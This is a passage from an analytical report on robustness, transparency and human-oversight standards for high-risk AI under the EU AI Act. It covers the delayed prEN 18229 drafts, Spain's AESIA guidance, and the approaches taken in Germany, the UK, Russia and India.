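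The design duties in Articles 13 to 15 were due to start in August 2026. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, described a two-year transition for the uses in Annex III and a three-year transition for products. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring network from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

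| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly; supply instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it throughout the life cycle |
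| 86 | Deployer | Explain to an affected person the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

### What the articles demand

Article 15 neither defines robustness nor sets a minimum, so a manufacturer cannot tell from it whether a network that loses 6 points of accuracy in fog is robust enough. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Read literally, this would forbid giving up any resilience to reduce cost or improve accuracy, but the word "appropriate" in paragraph 1 suggests a less strict requirement.

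Paragraph 4 also suggests redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans. A copy of a network in a second data centre protects against a power cut, but it will misread the same foggy image as the original. Robustness to fog requires a backup that fails in different conditions from the original, such as radar.

Systems that keep learning after release must also be designed to limit feedback loops. If a lender's network wrongly rejects everyone from one postcode, it collects no data on whether those people would have repaid a loan, so retraining it on its own results will not correct the mistake.

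Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks, including adversarial examples. The international draft on statistical tests, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, instead treats resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness. A provider that has followed the international draft will therefore have to divide its results between two European standards, one for accidental changes and one for deliberate ones.

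Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The buyer of a road camera should therefore be able to read that fog lowers its accuracy. This duty is useful even without a minimum level, because a buyer can compare two products.

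Article 13 requires output that a deployer can interpret, not a model that people can read directly. Post-hoc explanations might meet that requirement, and the instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They also have to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The doctors in the earlier example followed wrong advice more often once they had explanations, so a provider could improve interpretation under Article 14 while making automation bias worse.

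Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision affecting her on an Annex III system. It covers most of these systems, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and data-protection law has a similar right that the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted in credit-scoring cases. Since Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

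A bank that gave a justification as ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines it would probably not satisfy Article 86, because the grounds in such a justification may have played no part in the decision. The Act requires an explanation of the main elements of "the decision taken", and that wording fits the real causes better.

### What a harmonised standard would add

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then checks them against the Act and decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission, this means that an authority has to prove that the system breaks the law. An annex to the standard maps legal requirements to its clauses, and the presumption covers only the requirements listed there.

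For the bank's supplier, a cited standard would mainly reduce legal risk. The supplier assesses its own system either way, so no outside body has to approve its robustness thresholds before it sells the network. A standard matters more to a provider of remote face recognition, which can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write if standards are not delivered. Otherwise the provider has to pay an independent body to assess its system.

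The presumption covers the design requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 to 15, but not Article 86. So even if a bank follows a good European standard, it will not be presumed to have given an applicant an adequate explanation.

### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request for standards, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published. According to a timeline presented to the Council of the EU, the standards were due in April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted an amended request, M/613, with a deadline of August 2026. The timeline already projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

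The requests cover ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight, but not explainability. Any European rules on explanations will therefore have to come mainly from the standards on transparency and human oversight.

Existing international standards could have saved time, but JTC 21, the joint European committee on AI, declined to develop the trustworthiness and risk-management standards with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for JTC 21's group on inclusiveness. As an example of the difficulty of using international standards, the Commission cites ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system for AI but whose aims and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act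 requires.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, which they described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that does well in the public enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, to skip the formal vote that normally follows. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next edition, so a standard could be published with a weak robustness clause even if a consumer group had pointed out the weakness.

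### How robustness became Part 5

In November 2024, JTC 21 had a single working draft called the *AI Trustworthiness Framework*. A participant described it in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning they apply to every sector. JTC 21 then split it in two. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), by February 2026 Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness. The working group had dealt with the last objections to Part 2 in late January and was about to send it to the Commission.

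Part 2 never reached public enquiry in that form. In March, ISS, the Serbian standards institute, registered a Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's overview showed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and no longer included accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, opened separate projects for Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness under the series title *AI trustworthiness framework*.

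The old part numbers can be misleading. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but DIN's summary describes a document on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* also gives transparency as the subject of Part 2. An engineer who orders Part 2 for robustness tests will probably receive the wrong document.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
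| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German enquiry ended 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project opened 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | German project opened 4 August 2026, with no draft listed that month |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
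| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Approved and published in summer 2026 |

None of the seven has a recorded citation in the Official Journal. The Commission cannot cite the first six yet because they are still drafts or projects. It could cite the seventh, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's catalogue marks "Not Harmonized".

EN 18286 failed its enquiry in January 2026 because too few countries voted in favour and those countries represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments. The formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June. The standard sets out how a provider should organise its work, including verification, changes to a system and monitoring after sale. A company can therefore already set up a conforming process for testing robustness, but no European standard yet specifies what the tests should contain.

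Part 5 will probably miss the first legal deadline, 2 December 2027. The cybersecurity standard is planned to take about eight months from the start of the enquiry to publication, and Part 1 is planned to take a year. Even at the faster pace, Part 5 would have to enter enquiry by the end of March 2027 to be published by the deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it. August 2028 is a more realistic date, which would help makers of medical devices more than lenders.

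### What the finished drafts contain

The cybersecurity draft is the most informative about attacks. The May 2026 text of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, has a clause on acceptance criteria and another on adversarial testing, with separate rules for identifying relevant attacks, designing the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. The attacker's knowledge matters because someone who can read a network's gradients is much more dangerous than someone who can only send it pictures. The European draft is clearly better structured than DIS 24029-3, which lists a few attacks and leaves the choice to the organisation. But a provider can replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies this in its documentation, so the draft's effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities read those justifications.

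The draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 14 closely. It has clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. It divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and monitoring continuously. A separate clause covers systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. The clause on testing for automation bias could help with the problem of persuasive explanations, because such a test has to measure how people respond to wrong advice.

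The draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* supports robustness after release by requiring systems to automatically record events, which can include changes in sensor values, data quality and accuracy. If a road camera begins to miss pedestrians after being fitted with a cheaper lens, the logs should help an investigator find out when the problem started. When the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

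The same draft uses the Act's definition of performance, an AI system's "ability … to achieve its intended purpose". In ISO/IEC 22989, performance is any measurable result. If Part 5 defines robustness as maintaining performance, as the international texts do, the two definitions of performance would lead to different tests. A camera whose accuracy falls from 96% to 90% has lost performance in the ISO sense, but under the Act's definition the loss matters only if the camera no longer achieves its intended purpose.

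### Why Europe took Part 1 of the international series and left Part 2

CEN approved the 2021 overview of robustness methods, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, as a European technical report on 17 December 2023, and CEN-CENELEC published it three days later without changes. They probably adopted it because it gives European drafters a shared account of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and because it contains no requirements that could conflict with the Act. BSI withdrew the separate British edition two months later, presumably because the European one replaced it.

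Part 2, on formal verification, is an International Standard that sets requirements, but its European adoption has stalled. CEN-CENELEC's project for an identical European edition completed a preliminary review on 10 January 2023, months before the standard was published, and has no later recorded stage. In June 2026, the work list of the British AI committee, BSI's *ART/1*, still showed the adoption as a proposal from December 2022. European engineers can use the international text but cannot expect it to give them a presumption of conformity.

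The delay hardly affects the bank's supplier, which would rarely choose formal methods. It matters more to makers of safety equipment that uses small networks, where proofs are practical. They could prove that no input in a given region causes a failure and still have no European standard under which to present the proof.

### What does Spain recommend in the meantime?

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has filled part of the gap with guides based on a pilot scheme for companies. Its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), is not binding. AESIA revised it in December 2025 and plans to update it as the standards develop. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future foundation for assessing robustness, but that reference is already out of date.

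The guide takes most of its method from ISO/IEC. It uses the four properties from the standard on formal verification (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and adds reliability. Its six assessment steps follow the workflow of the 2021 overview and share its weakness of letting a provider change the metrics after a failed test.

AESIA's worked example is a system that helps police spot false crime reports. The main worry is that a few keywords could decide the result and lead police to dismiss a true report. The testers choose equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words in each with random Spanish words, and study how the output changes.

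This test can miss the fault it is meant to detect. Suppose a report has 200 words and the network's answer depends on one of them. Replacing 10 words at random would replace that word, and so change the answer, in about 5% of copies. With a threshold of 10%, the network would pass even though one word decides its answer. The guide sets neither a threshold nor a number of copies. Replacing each word in turn would take 200 runs per report and would find that word every time. Testers should also count changes from true to false separately from changes from false to true, because AESIA considers it especially serious to label a true report as false.

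AESIA describes a check for the same system that it calls an incomplete formal method. The provider builds a function from the frequencies of certain words, fits it to a control group of reports, and compares its outputs with the network's. This is a useful comparison with a simpler model, but it proves nothing about any region of inputs. Two models that rely on the same keyword would agree perfectly. A provider that reported this check as formal verification would mislead anyone who knows the term from ISO/IEC.

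The guide's other example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The provider sets thresholds, keeps separate test data for each property, and combines statistical and empirical methods because it has found no suitable formal one. It analyses the results with AUC, which measures how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, and with lift, which compares the system's choices with random ones. Either metric measures robustness only if the provider calculates it before and after a perturbation. Promotions are usually rare, and the guide warns that AUC can be unsuitable when one class is rare.

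Its advice on missing data is better. The promotion system alerts staff when an employee's record has less information than average. It also produces a second ranking, using estimates of the missing values based on colleagues with complete records. This would help the nurse in the lender's example only if the database kept her skipped question as a blank, because a stored 0 would not appear to be missing.

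Other recommendations cover physical disturbances and hardware. Testers can model water drops on a lens, vibration or overexposure, play sounds that people cannot hear to a speech system, or push a robot while it learns. To prove robustness to drops on a lens, they need a function that draws the drops and a limit on how strong the effect can be, like the fog layer described earlier. The provider should test on hardware with the same memory, speed and numerical precision as the final product, which would catch the rounding faults that can void a proof. (The glossary needs care, because it swaps "forward transfer" and "backward transfer", two measures of how learning one task affects another. A company that relied on it could report the wrong one when checking whether its system forgets old tasks.)

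AESIA also wants the documentation to state minimum acceptable values for each robustness metric, and the system to alert a person or shut down when it cannot guarantee them. The provider chooses those values, so a Spanish company can follow the whole guide and still not know whether a supervisor will accept a 6-point loss in fog.

### Can one standard say what every system must be robust to?

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, argues that a horizontal standard cannot settle how to test robustness. According to the paper, robustness depends on which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which perturbations the system has to withstand, and where it operates. The use case, the data and the model together determine the relevant perturbations, and so the right tests and metrics. The paper also points out that the Commission requested a range of technical options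 that providers could choose from according to a system's purpose, which the planned standards did not yet offer.

Fog, darkness and a scratched lens matter for the road camera, while blank fields, a new web form and a recession matter for the lender's network. A clause that covers both has to say something like "test the perturbations relevant to the intended purpose", which leaves the provider to decide what is relevant. Two lenders could then both claim to comply, even if one chose much easier perturbations than the other.

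JTC 21 seems to have recognised the problem at one point. In May 2025, DIN's summary of the joint part on accuracy and robustness mentioned a planned method for adapting the general requirements to particular "stakeholders, domains or applications". The current summary of Part 4 on StandICT.eu lists only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and describes the document as not specific to any sector. The text itself may still include the method.

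There is still a good case for horizontal standards, because a general standard can specify the test procedure even if it cannot specify the perturbations. It can require a provider to set thresholds before testing, report the sample size, test against both random perturbations and deliberate attacks, and publish what it left out. These rules work equally well for camera systems and loan decisions, and most of the weaknesses in DIS 24029-3 come from their absence. A horizontal standard also covers new products that no sector committee has considered, and a company that sells one network to hospitals and factories would not have to satisfy two contradictory definitions of robustness.

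Sector-specific lists have their own weakness, because they depend on experts correctly guessing what will cause problems. Few committees would have predicted the harm that Saxena and colleagues found from resizing, and if a list left resizing out, manufacturers would have a reason not to test it.

The paper proposes keeping horizontal standards for common terms and principles, with standards for particular domains below them and a repository where providers can add new methods and lessons learned. This seems right, and the general layer should include a broad first screening, so that the domain lists are based on measured failures. JTC 21's programme already has some documents for particular tasks, such as evaluating computer vision and language systems. But these concern accuracy and are organised by type of data, so a hospital scanner and a road camera would come under the same document.

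### Who should decide?

Setting a robustness standard involves deciding what harm is acceptable. For example, a committee that allows a 10% failure rate for a camera that detects pedestrians has decided how many pedestrians it may miss. Companies that sell AI systems help write the standards they will have to meet, and critics object to their influence and to how little of it the public can see.

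Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* reports that the group argued the Commission had failed to ensure balanced representation of interests. The group also objected that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who worked on the standards and did not publish minutes. The European Ombudsman records that the group had already asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes of the working group on risk and quality management.

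The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In an April 2026 letter, she asked to meet Commission staff about whether the Commission has any legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). She cited a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court held that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment did not concern drafts. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight and €149.80 for the one on cybersecurity, so a citizen who wants to study both before commenting would pay at least €255.

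CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small companies, universities and civil society. ETUC itself helped write the draft on risk management. Commission officials attend meetings as observers. National bodies cast the votes, so companies cannot approve a standard on their own. The failed enquiry on EN 18286 shows that those votes can stop a draft.

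These safeguards work better against a plainly bad draft than against a small choice inside an acceptable one, such as whether a provider "shall" or "should" try a second kind of attack. Experts settle such choices in the working groups, where a large company can afford to send people for years and a patients' association usually cannot. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for funding and easier access for the weaker groups. The emergency measures of 2025 moved in the opposite direction by giving the late drafts to a small group of people who were already active.

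Excluding providers would make the standards worse, because their engineers know how networks fail in use. A better remedy would be to publish each expert's employer, along with the reasons for every threshold and every "should" in Part 5. JTC 21 could start now, since it has not yet submitted a draft of Part 5 for public enquiry.

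## What do Germany, the United Kingdom, Russia and India add to the international texts?

Some countries acted on robustness long before Europe's Part 5 project began. Germany, for example, wrote its own specification in 2020. The United Kingdom publishes the international texts and leaves most of the testing to assurance firms. Russia translates the texts. India has a rating scheme for fairness and wants to add one for robustness. None of the four countries yet has a general law that requires companies to test neural networks for robustness, but Germany will have one when Article 15 of the EU's AI Act starts to apply.

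### Germany starts with the threat

DIN's series on AI quality is called DIN SPEC 92001. Interested firms and institutes write a DIN SPEC within months, DIN checks that it doesn't conflict with existing standards, and it can later become the basis for a full German standard.

Part 1 (2019) contains a "quality metamodel", a general plan for organising the quality requirements of an AI module. An AI module is the part of a larger product that uses AI, such as the pedestrian detector in a car's camera unit. The plan divides the module's life cycle into phases and names three pillars of quality: functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. An assessor who follows it must assess robustness separately from accuracy, as under ISO/IEC 25059.

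Part 2 (2020), on robustness, suggests that developers and operators sort their modules into risk categories and match each module's robustness to its risk, according to *Robust AI*, DIN's short account of the project. It has 53 technical requirements, each with a priority category. A company that makes both a film recommender and a pedestrian detector could therefore spend most of its effort on the detector.

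DIN SPEC 92001-2 goes through the same five steps twice, once for adversarial examples and once for "corruption", which includes natural disturbances and shifts in the data. Here is how the steps might look for a camera that reads road signs, with invented details:

| Step | Stickers that someone puts on a sign | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | The camera may misread 1 altered sign in 100 | Accuracy may fall by 5 points |
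| Threat model analysis | The attacker can reach the sign, but not the camera's software | Fog lowers contrast, most of all for distant signs |
| Likelihood and impact analysis | No known cases; a missed stop sign could kill someone | 40 mornings a year; the same possible harm |
| Robustness evaluation | Print stickers and film the sign from a moving car | Simulate fog, then drive in real fog |
| Mitigations | Compare each sign with a map | Warn the driver when contrast is low |

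The international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, has no equivalent of the threat model, which sets out what an attacker can reach. A manufacturer of car cameras can therefore follow the draft by altering pixels with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, even though hardly anyone could edit the pixels inside a moving car. With a threat model, the manufacturer would test stickers instead. A website that accepts pictures from anyone would still test altered pixels, because an attacker could upload them.

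DIN also wants companies to carry out these steps in digital, simulated or physical environments, depending on where the module will work. A sticker that fools a network on a screen, for example, may not fool it on a wet sign seen from an angle.

The weakest step is probably the estimate of likelihood. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but a new kind of attack has no such records, and it can become common as soon as someone publishes the instructions. A company that writes "no known cases" could give the attack a low priority and barely test it. The specification also covers risk in more detail than measurement. About eight of its roughly 21 pages on the two kinds of disturbance deal with likelihood and impact, and only four deal with evaluating robustness. DIS 24029-3 is more detailed on metrics, so a manufacturer could sensibly use the German text to choose its tests and the international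 one to measure the results.

Part 3 (2023), a guide to explainability, discusses why AI systems are opaque and which explanations could help which people at each stage of the life cycle. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers much the same topics, and neither document sets a pass mark for an explanation.

The series is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. It gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard. Anyone can download Part 2 for free, while DIN charges for the European drafts.

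There is little public evidence that anyone uses Part 2. About twenty organisations, including Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary and TÜV Süd Auto Service (part of a large testing company), wrote it in 18 months. Such firms could apply it, but DIN names no product that anyone has tested with it. DIN also promotes its SPECs as "an effective marketing instrument" for the companies behind them, so a firm's name on the document is weak evidence that its engineers follow it.

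Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write Part 2, also worked with the University of Göttingen and others on a report, TR 103 910, for ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report provides metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security. It recommends risk-based testing, in which testers concentrate on the failures that would matter most.

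### The United Kingdom leaves the choice of test to the market

British engineers mostly get the international text under a British number. That number can change while the text stays the same, which can confuse anyone who cites it in a contract. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI). Assessment of the robustness of neural networks. Overview* (2021), the withdrawn British edition of Part 1, was probably renumbered this way, because a companion report, BSI's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), got a new number in February 2024 to match the European edition but kept its content. A contract that cites the old number should still make sense, but the parties would do better to cite the European number.

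BSI writes some AI standards itself, such as BS 30440 (2023), a framework for validating AI products in healthcare. For most other products, the government relies on guidance and on companies that sell assurance. *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024), a guide from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. It lists techniques ranging from risk assessment and bias audits to formal verification. The list helps a buyer decide what kind of service to ask for, but the guide doesn't specify perturbations, sample sizes or thresholds.

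The flexibility is useful because a hospital scanner and a chatbot need different tests, but it also means that results from different firms may not be comparable. Two British assurance firms could test the same product, one with a weak attack and the other with a strong one, and report very different figures. A buyer who saw only one figure could not tell how demanding the test was.

In 2024 the government counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. Reviewing a company's policies also counts as assurance, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the firms test robustness.

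The British editions and the assurance guide are voluntary. The ICO's guidance on explanations is not binding either, but the data-protection law behind it is. A British lender therefore faces more legal pressure to explain its network's decisions than to show that the network can handle a blank field.

### Russia translates, and keeps its own tests for particular sectors

Russia adopted the 2021 overview of robustness methods a year before Europe did. The Russian edition is GOST R 70462.1-2022, *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), whose title ends with "assessment of the robustness of neural networks". The translators borrowed the English word as *robastnost*. The usual Russian word, *ustoychivost*, can also mean "stability", which the international series treats as a separate property.

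The Russian edition appears to contain no technical changes. Its full number joins the Russian and international numbers with a slash, which is Russia's normal form for adopting a technical report unchanged. The bibliography also suggests this, since its 100 entries include a British code of practice for testing driverless cars but no Russian law or standard. The newest entries date from 2020, the year of the first VNN-COMP, so a Russian engineer who relied on this text alone would miss most of the progress in formal verification.

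There seems to be no Russian edition of Part 2, the standard on formal verification, so Russia has the part of the series that describes methods but not the part that sets requirements.

Two other texts cover terms and transparency. GOST R 71476-2024 adapts the general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, so its definition of robustness may differ from the international one. The Russian foreword normally states how closely the two texts correspond. GOST R 72515-2026, on transparency, contains no tests but keeps the four levels of ISO/IEC 12792, according to the contents list from the Institute of the Information Society. One of its stated aims is to provide a basis for transparency standards for specific technologies, industries and regions, so more detailed Russian rules may follow.

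Russia's own tests are in standards for particular sectors. For example, GOST R 59921.2-2021 covers the programme and methods for technical tests of AI in clinical medicine. One advantage of this approach is that experts in a field can specify the disturbances that matter there, such as a different brand of scanner. But only the general overview applies to products in sectors without such a standard.

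Under Russia's 2015 law on standardisation, national standards are generally voluntary, but a manufacturer that publicly declares that its product conforms to one must comply with it. This has little effect for GOST R 70462.1, which is an overview and sets no requirements that a network could fail. A manufacturer could say that it tested a network "in accordance with GOST R 70462.1" after a week of attacks or after a few hours of tests on blurred photographs. Public evidence that companies use the standard is also hard to find.

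### India gives fairness a score

One of India's two routes to a standard is to adopt international texts, as the Bureau of Indian Standards has done for all its published AI standards. These include the standard on formal verification, whose European adoption is stalled, but the Bureau classifies none of them as a method of test.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of India's Department of Telecommunications, writes its own standards. In 2023 it published TEC 57050:2023, a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. TEC wants to use it as the model for a robustness standard.

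Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe the procedure. Two of them work at TEC. The assessment has three steps:

1. A questionnaire about the data, the model and the setting sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias.
2. The assessors choose fairness metrics and set a threshold for each.
3. They test the system in various scenarios and compare the results for different groups.

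Suppose a lender's network approves 60% of men and 48% of women. The statistical parity difference, which is the women's approval rate minus the men's, is −0.12. Among applicants who would repay, the network approves 90% of men and 82% of women, so the equal opportunity difference is −0.08. Both measures would be 0 if the approval rates were equal in each comparison.

TEC's standard then combines such figures. A Bias Index brings together the metrics for one protected attribute, such as sex, and a Fairness Score brings together the indices for all the attributes. A score near 1 means little bias. A simple way to build figures of this kind is to take root mean squares:

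Bias Index = √[(g₁² + … + gₙ²) / n]

Fairness Score = 1 − √[(B₁² + … + Bₘ²) / m]

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gaps between each metric and its ideal value, and B₁ to Bₘ are the indices for the m attributes. The lender's index for sex is √[(0.12² + 0.08²) / 2], or about 0.10. If sex is the only attribute, the score is 0.90.

If the assessors add four attributes on which the network treats everyone equally, the score rises to 0.95, although nothing has improved for women. Any average has this problem, so a buyer should ask for both the overall score and the index of each attribute, which the standard also produces.

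*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022), which introduced the score, tested it by training a model on biased and unbiased versions of several datasets, and the score correctly identified the biases. This result is good evidence that the score responds to bias, but it doesn't show what score is good enough for a bank or a hospital.

The standard covers only tabular data and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Agarwal and colleagues want to extend it to images, text and language models, and some of the methods they suggest amount to robustness tests. One replaces "he" with "she" in a set of test sentences, a perturbation in the terms of DIS 24029-3, and checks that performance stays the same. Another trains a model on one collection of images and gives it out-of-distribution input from others. They also suggest saliency maps, which need more caution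 because several popular kinds did poorly in the tests by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues.

### Has India issued its robustness standard?

TEC does not appear to have issued the robustness standard yet. In November 2024, *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (Suraksha P, 2024) reported that TEC had proposed voluntary standards for assessing and rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. In BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards*, Niraj Verma, a senior official at the Department of Telecommunications, also described the work as under way. In September 2025, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) still described the standard as in development, "along similar lines" to the fairness standard.

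The most specific public account of the plan is Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, a brief summary of a news story. It lists connected cars, drones, satellite internet and healthcare among the uses. Companies might certify themselves and publish ratings on measures such as how long they take to restore a system after an outage.

Recovery time is useful for a telephone network, but it measures almost nothing of what the international texts call robustness. If a car camera mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow in fog, the camera is still running, so there is no outage to time. A system could be rated excellent for recovery and still fail every test in DIS 24029-3.

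A single robustness score would share the Fairness Score's weakness. If nine perturbations did not reduce a network's accuracy but resizing the image lowered it by 30 points, the same root-mean-square formula would give a score of about 0.91. Such a case is likely, since Saxena and colleagues found that a few corruptions tend to cause most of the harm. TEC could avoid the problem by publishing the worst result next to the average.

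Industry has its own ideas about what such a standard should measure. Govindarajulu and Dash (2024), in *AIShield Information for NIST*, set out a proposal with an appendix on telecom networks. AIShield is a Bosch start-up that sells security tests for AI and has contributed to working groups of India's Department of Telecommunications and the Bureau of Indian Standards. It sent this document to the American standards institute NIST, so it is not a TEC draft, but it does show what a more technical rating could include:

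| Concern | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Accuracy, precision, F1 score, size of errors |
| Speed | Response time |
| Evasion, where an attacker alters inputs | Share of samples that the attack gets misclassified |
| Extraction, where an attacker copies the model | Accuracy of the copy relative to the original |
| Poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training data | Share of the data that may be corrupted |
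| Sponge attack, where inputs are built to slow the model down | Increase in response time |
| Drift | Change in the incoming data, or in results compared with those expected |

Sponge attacks, which slow a neural network down, are a good addition for telecoms because a network that routes calls can fail its users by giving the right answer too late. A test that checks only the answers would miss this. Under the proposal, testers also assume an attacker of the highest skill, which is stricter than DIS 24029-3. As is usual for such measures, the one for evasion counts only the failures that the chosen attack can find.

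AIShield proposes that companies test a system once before release and then monitor it continuously, with alerts and fallback plans for when performance crosses a threshold. This would suit a phone network, where traffic changes from month to month. AIShield sells tools for both stages, so it would benefit commercially from this approach.

### Who has to use India's standards?

The fairness standard is currently voluntary. Agarwal and Nene report that Indian certification is at an early stage. The government is funding a tool called Nishpaksh to carry out the assessment, and there are proposals for universities to run voluntary testing labs, because universities are less likely than companies to have conflicts of interest. Developers assess their own systems but generally don't issue certificates based on the results. The standard's influence is clearest outside India, in a draft on judging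 the quality of voice chatbots by a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. The draft lists the Fairness Score and Bias Index.

India already has a legal route for making a robustness test compulsory. Telecom equipment there must be tested and certified. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that these tests focus on electromagnetic interference, safety and conventional security, and recommends adding fairness and robustness. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 specifies no AI standards, according to *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025), but it lets the government designate critical networks and set security standards for them.

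The government has started to use the Act for AI, but to standardise records of failures rather than tests. In April 2026, the Department of Telecommunications' *S.O. 2082(E)* (2026) notified TEC 57090:2025, which sets out how to structure and classify entries in a database of AI incidents. The notice's only other standard is a test guide for microducts, the thin tubes that carry optical fibre. If operators fill in the database carefully, TEC could learn from it which failures are common, and tests for those failures could then be included in a robustness standard.

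India's telecom regulator, TRAI, may do more to create demand for tests. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecoms (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). Operators would need board-approved AI policies, a risk classification, human oversight and a process for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard, *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos*, 2026). They would also be answerable for AI they buy from vendors (Hindustan Times, *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator*, 2026), which would give them a strong reason to demand robustness results in their purchase contracts. Until TEC finishes its standard, each operator will have to decide which tests to ask for, so a vendor could face different tests of the same network from different customers.

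## How do China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore approach the same tests?

Chinese banks have had a standard with numerical limits since 2021, while Indian telecom operators still have to choose their own robustness tests. The main documents in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore describe tests or duties, and the organisations that apply them set the limits.

### How binding is a Chinese standard?

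The prefix of a Chinese standard shows whether it is mandatory. GB marks a mandatory national standard, and companies may not sell products that fail it, while GB/T marks a recommended one. Government bodies publish industry standards under their own letters, such as YD/T for telecoms and JR/T for finance, where "/T" also means "recommended". Standards published by associations start with "T/". A recommended standard binds a company if a law or contract cites it, or if the company publicly declares that its product conforms to it.

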